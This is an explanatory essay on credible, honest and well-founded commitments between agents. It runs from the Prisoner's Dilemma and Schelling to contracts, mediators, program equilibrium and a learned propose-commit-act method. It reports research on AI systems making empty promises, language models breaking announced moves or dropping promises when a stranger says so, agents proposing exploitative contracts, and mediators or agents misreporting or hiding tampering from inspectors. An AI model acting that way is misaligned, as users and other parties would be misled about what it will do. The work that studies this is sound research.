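# Credible commitments between learning agents when their beliefs may be false

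## What makes a commitment credible, honest and well founded?

A commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future actions and makes known to others. The agent may be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. The restriction can come from a signed contract, a deposit that the agent loses if it backs out, or a reputation that it wants to protect. Commitments matter wherever two parties could gain by acting together but neither can trust the other to do its part. Economists and game theorists have studied them since the 1950s, at first mostly in situations where all parties know what each stands to gain or lose. Artificial intelligence researchers have since begun studying them too, because programs that learn from experience now make promises to people and to one another, and can be wrong about the world, themselves and the party they are dealing with.

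### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each player gets depends on what all of them choose. A payoff is a number that stands for how much a player values an outcome, and a strategy is a plan of what the player will do in every situation that might come up.

The best-known game of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for a bank robbery and put them in separate cells. The prosecutor makes each the same offer: whoever confesses while the other stays silent goes free. Call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and count each year in prison as −1. With Tanya's payoff first, the game might look like this:

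| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Tanya defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If he defects, she gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting saves her a year whatever he does, which makes it a dominant strategy. Cinque's position is the same, so both defect and serve two years, although they would have served one if both had cooperated. Any payoffs in the same order produce the same result, and each prisoner needs to know only his or her own payoffs, not what the other wants.

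Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of every player's strategy in which each strategy maximises that player's own expected payoff, given the strategies predicted for the others. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either prisoner would serve a year less by defecting.

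EconPort's *Commitment Problems and Devices*, a teaching page for economics students, raises the question of why the prisoners don't simply agree to keep quiet. They don't because talking doesn't change the payoffs in the table. If Tanya promises silence and Cinque believes her, his best reply is to confess and go free. If he doesn't believe her, his best reply is still to confess. Tanya still gains a year by breaking her word, and Cinque can work that out. Her promise also gives him no evidence that she means it, since she would use the same words if she didn't. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for announcements like this, which don't change the payoffs and aren't binding.

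The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* finds this problem in the work of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. One neighbour helps another build a house in return for a promise of help with his own. Once the first house is built, its owner can break the promise and keep the benefit of the labour without giving any in return. Hobbes's remedy was a government that punishes people who break promises. The table shows how large the punishment must be. If a defector pays a fine of f, defecting against a cooperator yields 0 − f, while cooperating yields −1. Against a defector, defecting yields −2 − f, while cooperating yields −3. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases when f is greater than 1. With a fine of 1.5, staying silent, which is the cooperative choice, is the dominant strategy, so each prisoner serves one year and neither pays the fine.

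### Gaining by giving up options

The fine helps each prisoner by making one of the prisoner's own options worse. Having an option can harm a person even if nobody forces them to take it, because other people respond to it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, built a theory on this point.

A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. Simply saying he won't pay more than $16,000 doesn't convince the seller, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $16,500 would now cost him $21,500 in total, more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he won't pay more is now true, which makes it easier to prove than a bluff. A seller who would rather sell for $16,000 than not sell has to accept.

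The tactic works only if the buyer cannot undo the bet and the seller can see it. Schelling added that the seller might find the third party and pay him to release the buyer. He also noted that both sides might commit to incompatible prices in letters that cross in the post, in which case there is no sale.

Unlike the commitment in the house sale, which comes at the other party's expense, a promise binds an agent for the other party's benefit, but it can also benefit the agent making it. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because it could not give lenders a reason to trust it.

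Follow-through is most in question with threats, since the threatener would usually prefer not to act on them. The standard test is subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965; Myerson traces Selten's interest in such problems to Schelling. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some point on. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. In a short game where players take turns, one can check this by working out what the last mover would do, then what the player before would do knowing that, and so on back to the beginning.

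A shop has a town to itself, and a rival is thinking of opening there. If the rival stays away, the rival gets 4 and the shop gets 10. If the rival opens, the shop can start a price war, which leaves both with 3, or share the market, which gives both 6. The shop threatens a price war. There is a Nash equilibrium in which the rival stays away and the shop plans to fight. The rival prefers 4 to 3, and the shop loses nothing by planning a price war it never has to start. But the threat is not credible, because once the rival has opened, the shop must choose between 3 and 6 and will take 6. A rival who sees this will open.

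Suppose the shop signs a contract, in full view of the rival, that imposes a penalty of more than 3 if it shares the market. Sharing was the shop's better response to a new store, but the penalty makes it worse than fighting. The rival therefore stays away, and the shop earns 10 instead of 6. By the same check, a bare promise is not credible in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the prisoners choose in turn. Once the first prisoner has stayed silent, the second gets −1 by keeping a promise to do the same and 0 by breaking it.

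### Agents that learn, and what they believe

So far the players have known which game they are in. A learning agent, which changes its behaviour or beliefs through experience, often has to find out. The basic terms for describing such an agent come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The reward is a number the program receives after it acts. The policy is the rule that determines which action it takes, or the probability of each action, given what it observes. A value estimate is its current guess at the total reward it will collect from some situation onward, or after some action.

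Learning then consists of small corrections. Suppose a program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and estimates that cooperating is worth −1. In the next round it cooperates, the other player defects, and it receives −3. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards −3, the new estimate is −1.2. After enough rounds like this, the estimate for cooperating falls below the estimate for defecting, and the program's policy changes. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns mainly by adjusting billions of internal numbers during training. After training, it can still adapt to what it reads within a conversation.

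Some learning agents store a probability for each hypothesis they consider, so their beliefs are explicit. In others the beliefs are implicit. An agent that values cooperation at −1 in effect expects the other player to cooperate, even if no part of it represents that player. A language model's beliefs are harder to identify, because researchers have to infer them from what the model says and does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, distinguishes a model of the environment's true structure from a model of the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model. If the agent is sufficiently capable and knows enough about its environment, its honest answers are also true. Otherwise, honest answers and honest promises can both be false.

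An agent's beliefs can be false because it gives the truth too little probability or because it does not consider the truth at all. Suppose a venture's true success rate is 20%. One agent considers rates of 20% and 80%, and gives the correct one a probability of only 5%. Evidence can correct this agent. A failure is four times as likely under the correct rate, so three failures in a row raise that rate's probability from 5% to about 77%. Another agent considers only 50% and 80%. Failures will make it more and more confident in 50%, and it will never reach the true rate. This agent has a misspecified model, which is a set of hypotheses about the world that does not contain the truth.

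### Three properties that come apart

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as one that an actor could not back out of, or could back out of only by leaving itself much worse off. It calls the commitment credible when others believe the actor will follow through. This is a weak standard, because people can also believe someone who is deceiving them. On a stricter definition, a commitment is credible if others have good reason to believe the agent will carry it out. It is honest if the agent intends to keep it when making it, and well founded if the beliefs behind it are true, whether about the world, the agent's abilities or the other party.

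People tend to hear "you can rely on this promise" as covering all of that at once. The cases below pull the properties apart.

| Credible | Honest | Well founded | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A builder puts down a large deposit, means to finish a bridge by June, and has the crew and the solid riverbed to do it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The builder and the deposit are the same, but the riverbed cannot carry the bridge. |
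| Yes | No | Yes | A borrower signs a loan meaning never to repay, but earns enough to do so, and the lender can collect from his wages. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A kidnapped man sincerely swears not to identify his captor, who has no way to be sure of him. |
| No | Yes | No | A stranger with no track record sincerely promises delivery by a road that, unknown to him, a flood has closed. |
| No | No | Yes | Hobbes's neighbour could easily help with the second house and never intended to. |

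In Schelling's kidnapping case, both men would like the prisoner's promise to hold, but his sincerity isn't enough to make it credible. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might commit a crime in front of his captor, so that each could report the other. The prisoner needs a commitment device, which is whatever enforces a commitment. When the device is good enough, sincerity is also unnecessary, so the lender need not care what the borrower intends. This is why much of game theory can do without honesty. Subgame perfection depends on what an agent would gain or lose by acting, not on what it intended when it made the promise.

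But the test assumes the payoffs are correct. If they are wrong, a promise to do something foolish can pass it. Suppose the two prisoners have overlooked a law under which joint silence brings four years each, not one. If they trust the original table, the fine of 1.5 still deters them from betrayal, so both keep their word and serve four years instead of the two they would have served for mutual betrayal. The builder's deposit has the same defect, since it guarantees effort but doesn't test the riverbed. It may even make matters worse, because a builder who discovers the problem halfway through loses the deposit by stopping. Two agents that bind themselves to a joint investment can be trapped in the same way if the project is unsound.

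### Where the false belief can lie

The overlooked law and the weak riverbed are errors about the state of the world. An agent can be right about its own powers and everyone's motives and still act on a false belief about the world. The stakes can be much higher than a bridge. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system when an automated agent is responsible for carrying out a threat of retaliation and no human can question the alarm.

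An agent can also be wrong about what it is able to do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies AI assistants' promises to users of later actions that nothing in the assistant's tools, or in the software that runs it, can carry out. For example, an assistant with no means of delegating a call might say, "A colleague will call you back." The difficulty is partly one of principle, because an agent cannot directly commit another agent. An assistant can make an empty commitment without wishing to deceive, since it is saying what a human clerk would say, usually truthfully.

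Errors about the other party's aims are harder to check, because the other party may have reasons to hide them. In the house example, suppose the seller would never accept less than $17,000, but the buyer is sure that $16,000 is enough and makes his $5,000 bet. Any price between $17,000 and $20,000 would have suited both of them. After the bet, the buyer cannot afford any of those prices and the seller will not go lower, so they lose a $3,000 gain they could have shared. Learning agents can acquire such false confidence from their training. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating program trained against counterparts with too narrow a range of tactics may become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high.

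Parties can agree on every fact about the world and still disagree about what a promise is. Schelling imagined a society in which only some people treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Anyone who wrongly assumes that a speaker is one of these people will mistake a bargaining remark for a final offer. Something similar happens between language models. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six different games over ten rounds, with each model announcing its move before making it. Some models treated the announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting gap in payoffs appeared in the first round, and ten rounds of experience did not remove it.

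Models also differ over when a promise stops being binding. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests this in a simulated workplace chat, where the natural answer is that the person who received the promise can release the agent from it. Smaller models kept their promises even after that person had released them. Larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to. Nearly all the models resumed a dropped promise when a bystander told them to. The chat used scripted messages in English only, so the pattern may be different in real offices. Still, a colleague relying on one of these agents could see it abandon a task because a stranger told it to, even though the agent had not lied or misread any facts about the job.

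## How can learning agents bind themselves to one another?

Schelling's house buyer gained by binding himself, and he could do it without anyone's agreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who binds himself to cooperate in this way only makes himself worse off. Much of the later work on commitment is about what the players can do instead.

### Binding oneself alone

Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studied games with an extra first stage, in which each player can bind itself to some of its strategies and give up the rest. The players then play the game that remains. If Tanya gives up the option of confessing, Cinque still does best by confessing, and she serves three years instead of two. The same happens to Cinque if he gives it up first. So neither will give up confessing, whether or not the other already has.

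That holds for a single round, but Renou showed that when players repeat a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times, the power to commit can lead to an efficient outcome, one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. This is because a player can bind itself over several rounds to answering cooperation with cooperation and betrayal with betrayal, whereas in a single round it has no earlier moves to react to.

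In some other games a one-sided commitment pays well even in a single round. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through one in which a leader who commits first earns 3.5 instead of 2. The payoffs below, with the leader's first, fit those figures:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 2, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

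Up is the leader's dominant strategy. A follower that expects up plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to down, the follower plays right, and the leader again gets 2. If the leader instead commits to tossing a fair coin between up and down, the follower expects 0.5 from either reply. If it plays right, the leader gets 5 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 3.5. The leader can make right strictly better for the follower by committing to play up only 49% of the time, which lowers the leader's average to 3.47.

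The follower has to know about the coin. If it cannot observe the leader's policy, it will expect up and play left. Watching one round doesn't help much, since the follower sees only a single up or down. A learning leader can get around this by keeping its strategy fixed long enough for the follower to adapt. In the method from *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (Loftin, Çelikok et al., 2023), the leader shifts its strategy slightly in a random direction and keeps the new strategy for many rounds. It then uses its payoff after the follower has adapted to decide which way to move next. The leader never needs to know the follower's payoffs. The method provably converges to a local version of the leader's best commitment, but only if the follower adapts fast enough. If the leader moves on too soon, it will judge its strategy by a reply that the follower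 was still changing.

None of this helps Tanya, because Cinque's best reply to a silence he can count on is still to confess.

### Making one commitment depend on another

Tanya wants to say, "I'll stay silent if you will." Unlike unconditional commitments, conditional ones can together allow no outcome, or more than one. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Similarly, if one prisoner commits to matching the other's move and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both commitments. If both commit to matching, either joint silence or joint confession satisfies them.

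One solution is to make each commitment depend on the other player's commitment device rather than on the action it produces. For example, a shop can promise to match any price that a competitor has posted. Because the posted price is in print, it is always clear what the shop must charge.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a couple who are negotiating a divorce and face the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer and defects in every other case. Either spouse can also do without a lawyer. With the prisoners' numbers, and Tanya and Cinque in place of the couple, Tanya's payoffs are:

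| Tanya's choice | Cinque: flexible lawyer | Cinque: tough lawyer | Cinque: no lawyer, cooperates | Cinque: no lawyer, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Tough lawyer | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | −3 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| No lawyer, defects | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

In every column, a flexible lawyer does at least as well for her as any other choice. The same is true for Cinque. If both hire flexible lawyers, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching, because any switch makes the other side's lawyer defect. So they cooperate in a single round, without a fine or the prospect of future rounds.

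The theorem that gives the paper its name covers any two-player game with finitely many strategies. In such a game, some set of devices makes an equilibrium of every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. The players can use a lottery to mix outcomes, and each can always choose to play without a device.

"Every outcome" includes bad ones. Both players choosing tough lawyers is an equilibrium, since Tanya can't do better than −2 against a tough lawyer. A lopsided deal can also be an equilibrium. If a coin toss decides between joint silence and Tanya alone staying silent, she expects −2, the same as under mutual betrayal, while Cinque expects −0.5, which is a year and a half better. The theorem shows that devices can support cooperation, but it gives no reason to think that players will find the cooperative ones. Kalai and colleagues also describe their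 devices as mathematical constructions that may not be natural in real life.

Cooperation between the committed parties can also harm everyone else. When all sellers in a market promise to match each other's prices, no seller can win customers by cutting its own. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier results in which such promises make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

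### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make credible commitments to one another by revealing their code. Moshe Tennenholtz proposed this in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, both cooperate, and a player who submits anything else faces defection.

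The two programs pass the test only if they match character for character. If Tanya's programmer names a variable "other" and Cinque's names it "opponent", the programs defect against each other even though they would behave identically. Agents written separately by two companies would almost never pass.

FairBot, a program from 2014, bases its choice on what the other program does instead of how its code is written. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the standard example of this approach. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. No such proof exists for a program that always defects, so FairBot defects against it.

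When two FairBots meet, each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both cooperate. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate itself, which would make P true. The system can prove this from the way FairBot works, so it can also prove P. Both FairBots therefore find the proof and cooperate, even if their code is written differently.

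This is elegant, but it doesn't carry over to most programs, because no general procedure can work out what an arbitrary program will do. The problem is worse for today's learning agents, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. Lin and colleagues try to get round this by writing each agent's policy as readable code and having a language model interpret it. The model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in reply, and then revises that program using the payoffs from trial games and the results of software tests. Lin and colleagues report success in several standard coordination games and in a cooperative foraging task on a grid. They acknowledge that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had a similar idea first and presented it at a conference in 2025.

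The main difficulty in a coordination game is usually settling on the same plan, so success there is weaker evidence about games in which an agent gains by cheating. A language model that interprets code can also misread it. An agent that requires an exact match may refuse to cooperate with a harmless program. An agent that relies on a looser reading could make the same mistake, and it could also cooperate with a program that defects.

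Even a perfect reading of an agent's code is only useful if that code is what runs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists the ways this can fail, for example when the owner modifies the program after inspection or when nobody can inspect all of the code. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, adds that an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before making itself transparent, and an inspector would then find nothing wrong with the agent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines a less demanding arrangement, in which the other agents only need to be able to verify a commitment after the event. A promise to pay a certain sum if a certain outcome occurs meets this requirement, because anyone can check afterwards whether the money arrived.

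### Payments, mediators and cryptography

A contract can change the rewards for agents' choices while leaving them free to choose. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent RL* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2022) applied this to reinforcement learning by letting agents voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward. Suppose the two prisoners sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator transfers 1.5 to the cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator now yields −1.5, which is worse than the −1 for cooperating. Cooperating against a defector also yields −1.5, which is better than the −2 for defecting. Cooperation therefore becomes the dominant strategy and, as with Hobbes's fine, no transfer is made.

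Both sides have to agree to the contract. Jackson and Wilkie proved in 2005 that when each player can only promise payments on its own, the promises do not bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests contracts and mediators on language models, cites their result as a reason for having agents share benefits by agreement. *CoopEval* also notes that many things don't transfer well. For example, someone who gives up an object they are attached to may lose far more than the recipient gains.

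The parties to such a contract have to trust whoever transfers the payments, and trust that this enforcer knows what each agent did. They also have to be careful about which terms they accept. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that took nearly all the gains from cooperation and left the others only slightly better off than if they had refused.

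Agents can let a mediator decide for them. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev trained one in *Mediated multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). Each agent can either delegate its move to the mediator or act independently, and the mediator sees who has delegated before it chooses moves for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator would cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The agents learn to maximise their own rewards, while the mediator learns to maximise their total reward. In one version, the mediator must also satisfy a constraint designed to ensure that agents have no reason to stop following it.

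This depends heavily on the mediator's honesty. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a winner who bids $100 against $70 should pay $70. An auctioneer who has seen both bids can add a fake one at $99 and collect $29 more. A mediator between learning agents often has the same opportunity to cheat. Sun and colleagues argue that a mediator who vouches for agents' internal settings could take bribes to misreport them at little risk, since no single agent would have evidence of the cheating. The agents can also cheat by giving the mediator false reports of what they have seen or earned.

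Leskelä considers a more modest role for the third party, in which a much more powerful AI system only checks whether agents mean what they promise. The gap in power might have to be enormous, since nobody can predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain, even though a human brain is far larger. Her less demanding alternative is a chain of trust. If A can assess B, and B can assess C, then A and C can deal with each other through B. But if B is wrong about C, A inherits the error even though it made no mistake of its own.

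Cryptography can remove the need for a single trusted party. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers check, so no one party can quietly change the terms. Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways to ensure that such a device works as intended. It can produce a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program correctly, or the parties can watch for violations and punish them afterwards. In 2023, proofs were practical only for small neural networks, about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2, and made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. Most real systems therefore relied on watching and punishing. This works badly when a single violation can earn more than the penalty, and Sun and colleagues mention one such exploit that caused a $20 million loss.

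Agents must also trust the people who run the system. Someone decides the order in which the blockchain processes transactions. If that person sees a large purchase coming that will push up a price, they can buy first and sell to the purchaser at a profit. Even a perfectly secure device can act on false information. A smart contract that pays farmers after a flood needs a reading of the water level, and cryptography cannot ensure that the gauge works.

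### The propose, commit and act stages

In all of these designs, people had fixed a large part of the mechanism in advance. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, wanted agents to learn for themselves what to offer and when to accept, without side payments or a mediator. They defined a Markov Commitment Game. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and the agents' current actions. Each step of the game has three stages:

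1. **Propose.** Every agent observes the state and announces an action that it would take as its part of a deal.
2. **Commit.** Every agent sees all the proposals and says yes or no to the whole package.
3. **Act.** If everyone said yes, the proposed actions go ahead. If anyone said no, the proposals lapse and every agent acts as it likes.

An agent has a separate policy for each stage. Its proposal policy gives the probability of each offer it might make in the current state. Its commitment policy gives the probability of saying yes, given the state and everyone's offers. The agent uses its action policy only when there is no deal.

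This is a conditional commitment, but a simpler one than those of Kalai and colleagues or Tennenholtz. An agent reveals a single proposed action and then a yes or no, without having to publish its code or its whole decision rule, so the agents don't have to work out whose commitment depends on whose.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. Each prisoner proposes silence and accepts if the other has also proposed silence. Each refuses a deal in which only the other gets to confess, and confesses if there is no deal. If Tanya proposes to confess, Cinque refuses the deal and confesses, so she gets −2 at best instead of −1. The same happens if she rejects the deal in which both stay silent. She can't accept and then betray him, because once both have accepted, the game carries out the proposed actions.

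Mutual betrayal is still an equilibrium. If Cinque refuses every deal and confesses, Tanya can do no better than confess too. The learning method is meant to help the agents reach the better equilibrium instead.

### Learning through another agent's decision

Zhu and colleagues call the method differentiable commitment learning. Like much of reinforcement learning, it uses policy gradients. The program estimates how a small change in each of a policy's internal numbers would affect the agent's total reward, then moves each number in the direction that increases it. The agents are selfish, meaning each tries to raise its own reward.

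The method needs an estimate of what a set of joint actions is worth to an agent, usually written Q. Let s be the state, m the proposed actions and a the actions that the agents would take without a deal. The agent's expected reward is then:

P(everyone commits) × Q(s, m) + (1 − P(everyone commits)) × Q(s, a)

Each policy affects a different part of this sum. The action policy matters only in the second half, so it learns only from rounds without a deal. The commitment policy shifts the agent towards saying yes when Q(s, m) is larger than Q(s, a). The agent's answer affects the outcome only if all the others say yes. The proposal policy is more complicated, because an offer changes both the deal's value and the probability that the others accept it.

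The prisoners show why the second effect matters. Suppose Cinque always proposes silence, Tanya accepts any deal, and both confess if there isn't one. Cinque accepts with probability q when Tanya proposes silence and with probability r when she proposes to confess. Proposing silence gives her −1 if he accepts and −2 if he refuses, which averages to −2 + q. Proposing to confess gives her 0 if he accepts and −2 if he refuses, which averages to −2 + 2r. She gains by proposing silence more often if q > 2r.

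Early in training, Cinque may accept any offer half the time, so that q and r are both 0.5. Tanya then does better by proposing to confess. But Cinque gets −3 if he accepts that offer and −2 if he refuses, so he learns to refuse it, and r falls. Once r is less than half of q, Tanya does better by proposing silence.

In most multi-agent learning, Tanya's program would treat Cinque as part of its environment. It would have to learn from experience which offers he tends to refuse, while he kept changing. In differentiable commitment learning, the program instead uses Cinque's commitment policy to calculate how a change in Tanya's offer would change his probability of accepting, and how that would change her reward. This is called "differentiating through" his decision.

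A yes-or-no choice is hard to train because it has no slope. A tiny adjustment either leaves the answer unchanged or flips it completely. The standard remedy, which Zhu and colleagues use, is to replace the choice during training with a number that varies smoothly between 0 and 1. A setting called the temperature controls how smooth it is. In their Prisoner's Dilemma runs, they started with a high temperature and lowered it so that the number came closer to a real yes or no.

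They also added a constraint to steer agents away from the bad equilibrium. On average, the proposed actions must be worth at least as much to every agent as the actions they would take without a deal:

E[Q<sub>i</sub>(s, m)] ≥ E[Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a)] for every agent i

Here E is the average over the proposals or actions that the policies might produce. In practice this is a penalty rather than a hard rule. If a set of proposals would leave some agent worse off than no deal, training pushes the proposal policies away from it in proportion to the shortfall. The agents can still refuse any offer. But Tanya's program is now penalized when her offers would hurt Cinque, so her proposals are no longer based purely on self-interest.

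### What the experiments found

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with three others. One was independent learning, in which each agent uses a standard algorithm and ignores that the others are learning too. The other two were the learned contracts of Haupt and colleagues and the mediator of Ivanov and colleagues, which was tested with and without its constraint. Zhu and colleagues averaged the main results over ten runs that differed only in random seed.

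In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here for Tanya and Cinque, their agents settled on mutual cooperation. The probabilities of proposing it and committing to it both approached 1, while the probability of cooperating without a deal fell to 0. The unconstrained mediator came second, and the constrained mediator settled on neither cooperation nor defection. Independent learners and the contract method both ended in mutual defection.

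A contract that has the defector pay the cooperator 1.5 solves this game, as the arithmetic above shows, so the failure reported here is limited evidence against contracts. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the lack of hand-written rules and of a suitable range of contracts to choose from. Their comparison tests which method works without that help.

They ran two versions of their method. In the centralised version, each agent can use the others' actual policies during training, while in the decentralised version it has to estimate them from what it observes. The decentralised agents also reached cooperation, but their behaviour fluctuated more along the way. Suppose Cinque accepts a fair offer with probability 0.6 and a lopsided one with probability 0.2. Since 0.6 is more than twice 0.2, Tanya should offer silence more often. If she wrongly estimates the second probability at 0.4, she will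 offer silence less often. Cinque then adapts to her worse offers, which changes the behaviour she is trying to estimate. As her estimates approach his real policy, the fluctuations shrink.

In the next test, two agents make a sequence of decisions. They start at opposite ends of a row of four squares and move for 16 steps. Each square an agent advances towards the other's end adds 1 point per step to its own score and subtracts 2 from the other's. Advancing is the dominant strategy, but once both have crossed the row, each loses 3 points per step. If both stay on their starting squares, each gets 0. Agents using differentiable commitment learning gradually learned to stay there, while agents using the other methods did not.

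In the third game, no single-step deal could benefit both sides:

| | Agent 2 plays A1 | Agent 2 plays A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Agent 1 plays A2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A2 is the dominant action for each agent, but when both play it they get nothing. If they instead take turns giving way, each gains 2 in one round and loses 1 in the next, for a total of 8 points each over 16 rounds, before any discount for later rewards. The agent that gives way first needs to know that the other will do the same in the next round, so a one-round commitment is not enough. Zhu and colleagues extended the method to let agents commit to several steps at once, and the agents learned to alternate. However, an agent that discovers a problem after the first step has already committed to the next one.

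The last experiment tested larger groups with a public goods game. Each player decides whether to contribute to a common pot, which grows by half before the players share it. A player's own contribution returns less to that player than it cost, so everyone is tempted to let the others pay. Zhu and colleagues used five random seeds here and included the constraint on proposals:

| Agents | Share of proposals that everyone accepted | Total gain | Total gain if all contributed |
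|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 1.491 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 1.989 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 3.659 | 5.0 |

The last column is a calculation that assumes an equal split of the pot. Agreement stayed above 0.99 in every group, but the total gain was lower than if every agent had contributed fully. With five agents, it is what four contributors would produce, and with ten agents it is close to what seven would produce. These are also the smallest numbers of contributors for which contributing to the deal beats having no deal. If seven out of ten contribute 1 each, everyone receives 1.05 from the pot, so a contributor gains 0.05 and a free rider gains 1.05. With six contributors, each contributor would lose 0.1 and should refuse. The agents seem to have learned to accept any deal that left them slightly better off, even when others gained far more. Sun and colleagues worried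 about the same lopsidedness in learned contracts.

Larger groups also took longer to train, from 4 hours for two agents to 32 hours for ten. The number of possible combinations of proposals grows exponentially with the number of agents. Since every agent has a veto, one that refuses everything can block every deal.

### What the method takes for granted

The results depend on the game enforcing every deal, so that once all the agents have accepted, none of them can do anything else. Zhu and colleagues show that their agents can protect themselves by refusing offers from a partner who always proposes to defect, but the game prevents any partner from proposing to cooperate and then defecting. Outside the game, somebody would have to build the enforcement from the contracts, mediators or cryptographic devices described above, each of which also requires trust. *Emergence of Cooperation and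 Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) models commitments that are not binding. A commitment still forms only if both players accept it, and maintaining it slightly reduces both players' payoffs, but a player can accept and then defect, or leave the game altogether.

Every agent also sees the full state of the world. Zhu and colleagues divide failures of cooperation into information problems, where agents lack facts or have them wrong, and commitment problems, where agents have the facts but can't trust each other to act. Their game removes the first kind to study the second. The agents don't need to tell each other what they have seen, so they have no chance to lie about it. Even the decentralised agents know a lot about one another, because the published algorithm fits each agent's estimate of another's values to the rewards the other received. Separate companies would often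 keep their agents' rewards secret.

An agent that can see the full current state still doesn't know what a deal will be worth. Both the decision to commit and the constraint on proposals rely on learned estimates of value, which the agents can only check against outcomes they have experienced. When nearly every proposal ends in a deal, the agents gain little new experience of acting without one, so their estimates of that alternative may become outdated. Their estimates of the deal itself can also be wrong, especially for a project unlike anything in training. If two agents both overestimate a joint investment enough that it seems better than acting alone, the proposal will pass the constraint, both will accept it, and the deal will be binding.

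## Do language-model agents keep their promises?

Zhu and colleagues' game carries out every deal its agents accept, but language-model agents usually have to rely on promises that nothing enforces. They also learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people keeping their word even when it hurts them, so game theory alone can't predict whether these agents will keep their promises.

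### Announcements chosen by the experimenters

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six one-shot games with three, four or five players. Only one player in each group was a real model, and the others existed only as a list of announcements. In a three-player fishing game, for example, a model might read that it had publicly announced a catch of 2 fish and that the other two players had announced 4 each. It then chose its actual catch in private. The player's stated goal was to maximise its own payout, and there was no penalty for breaking an announcement.

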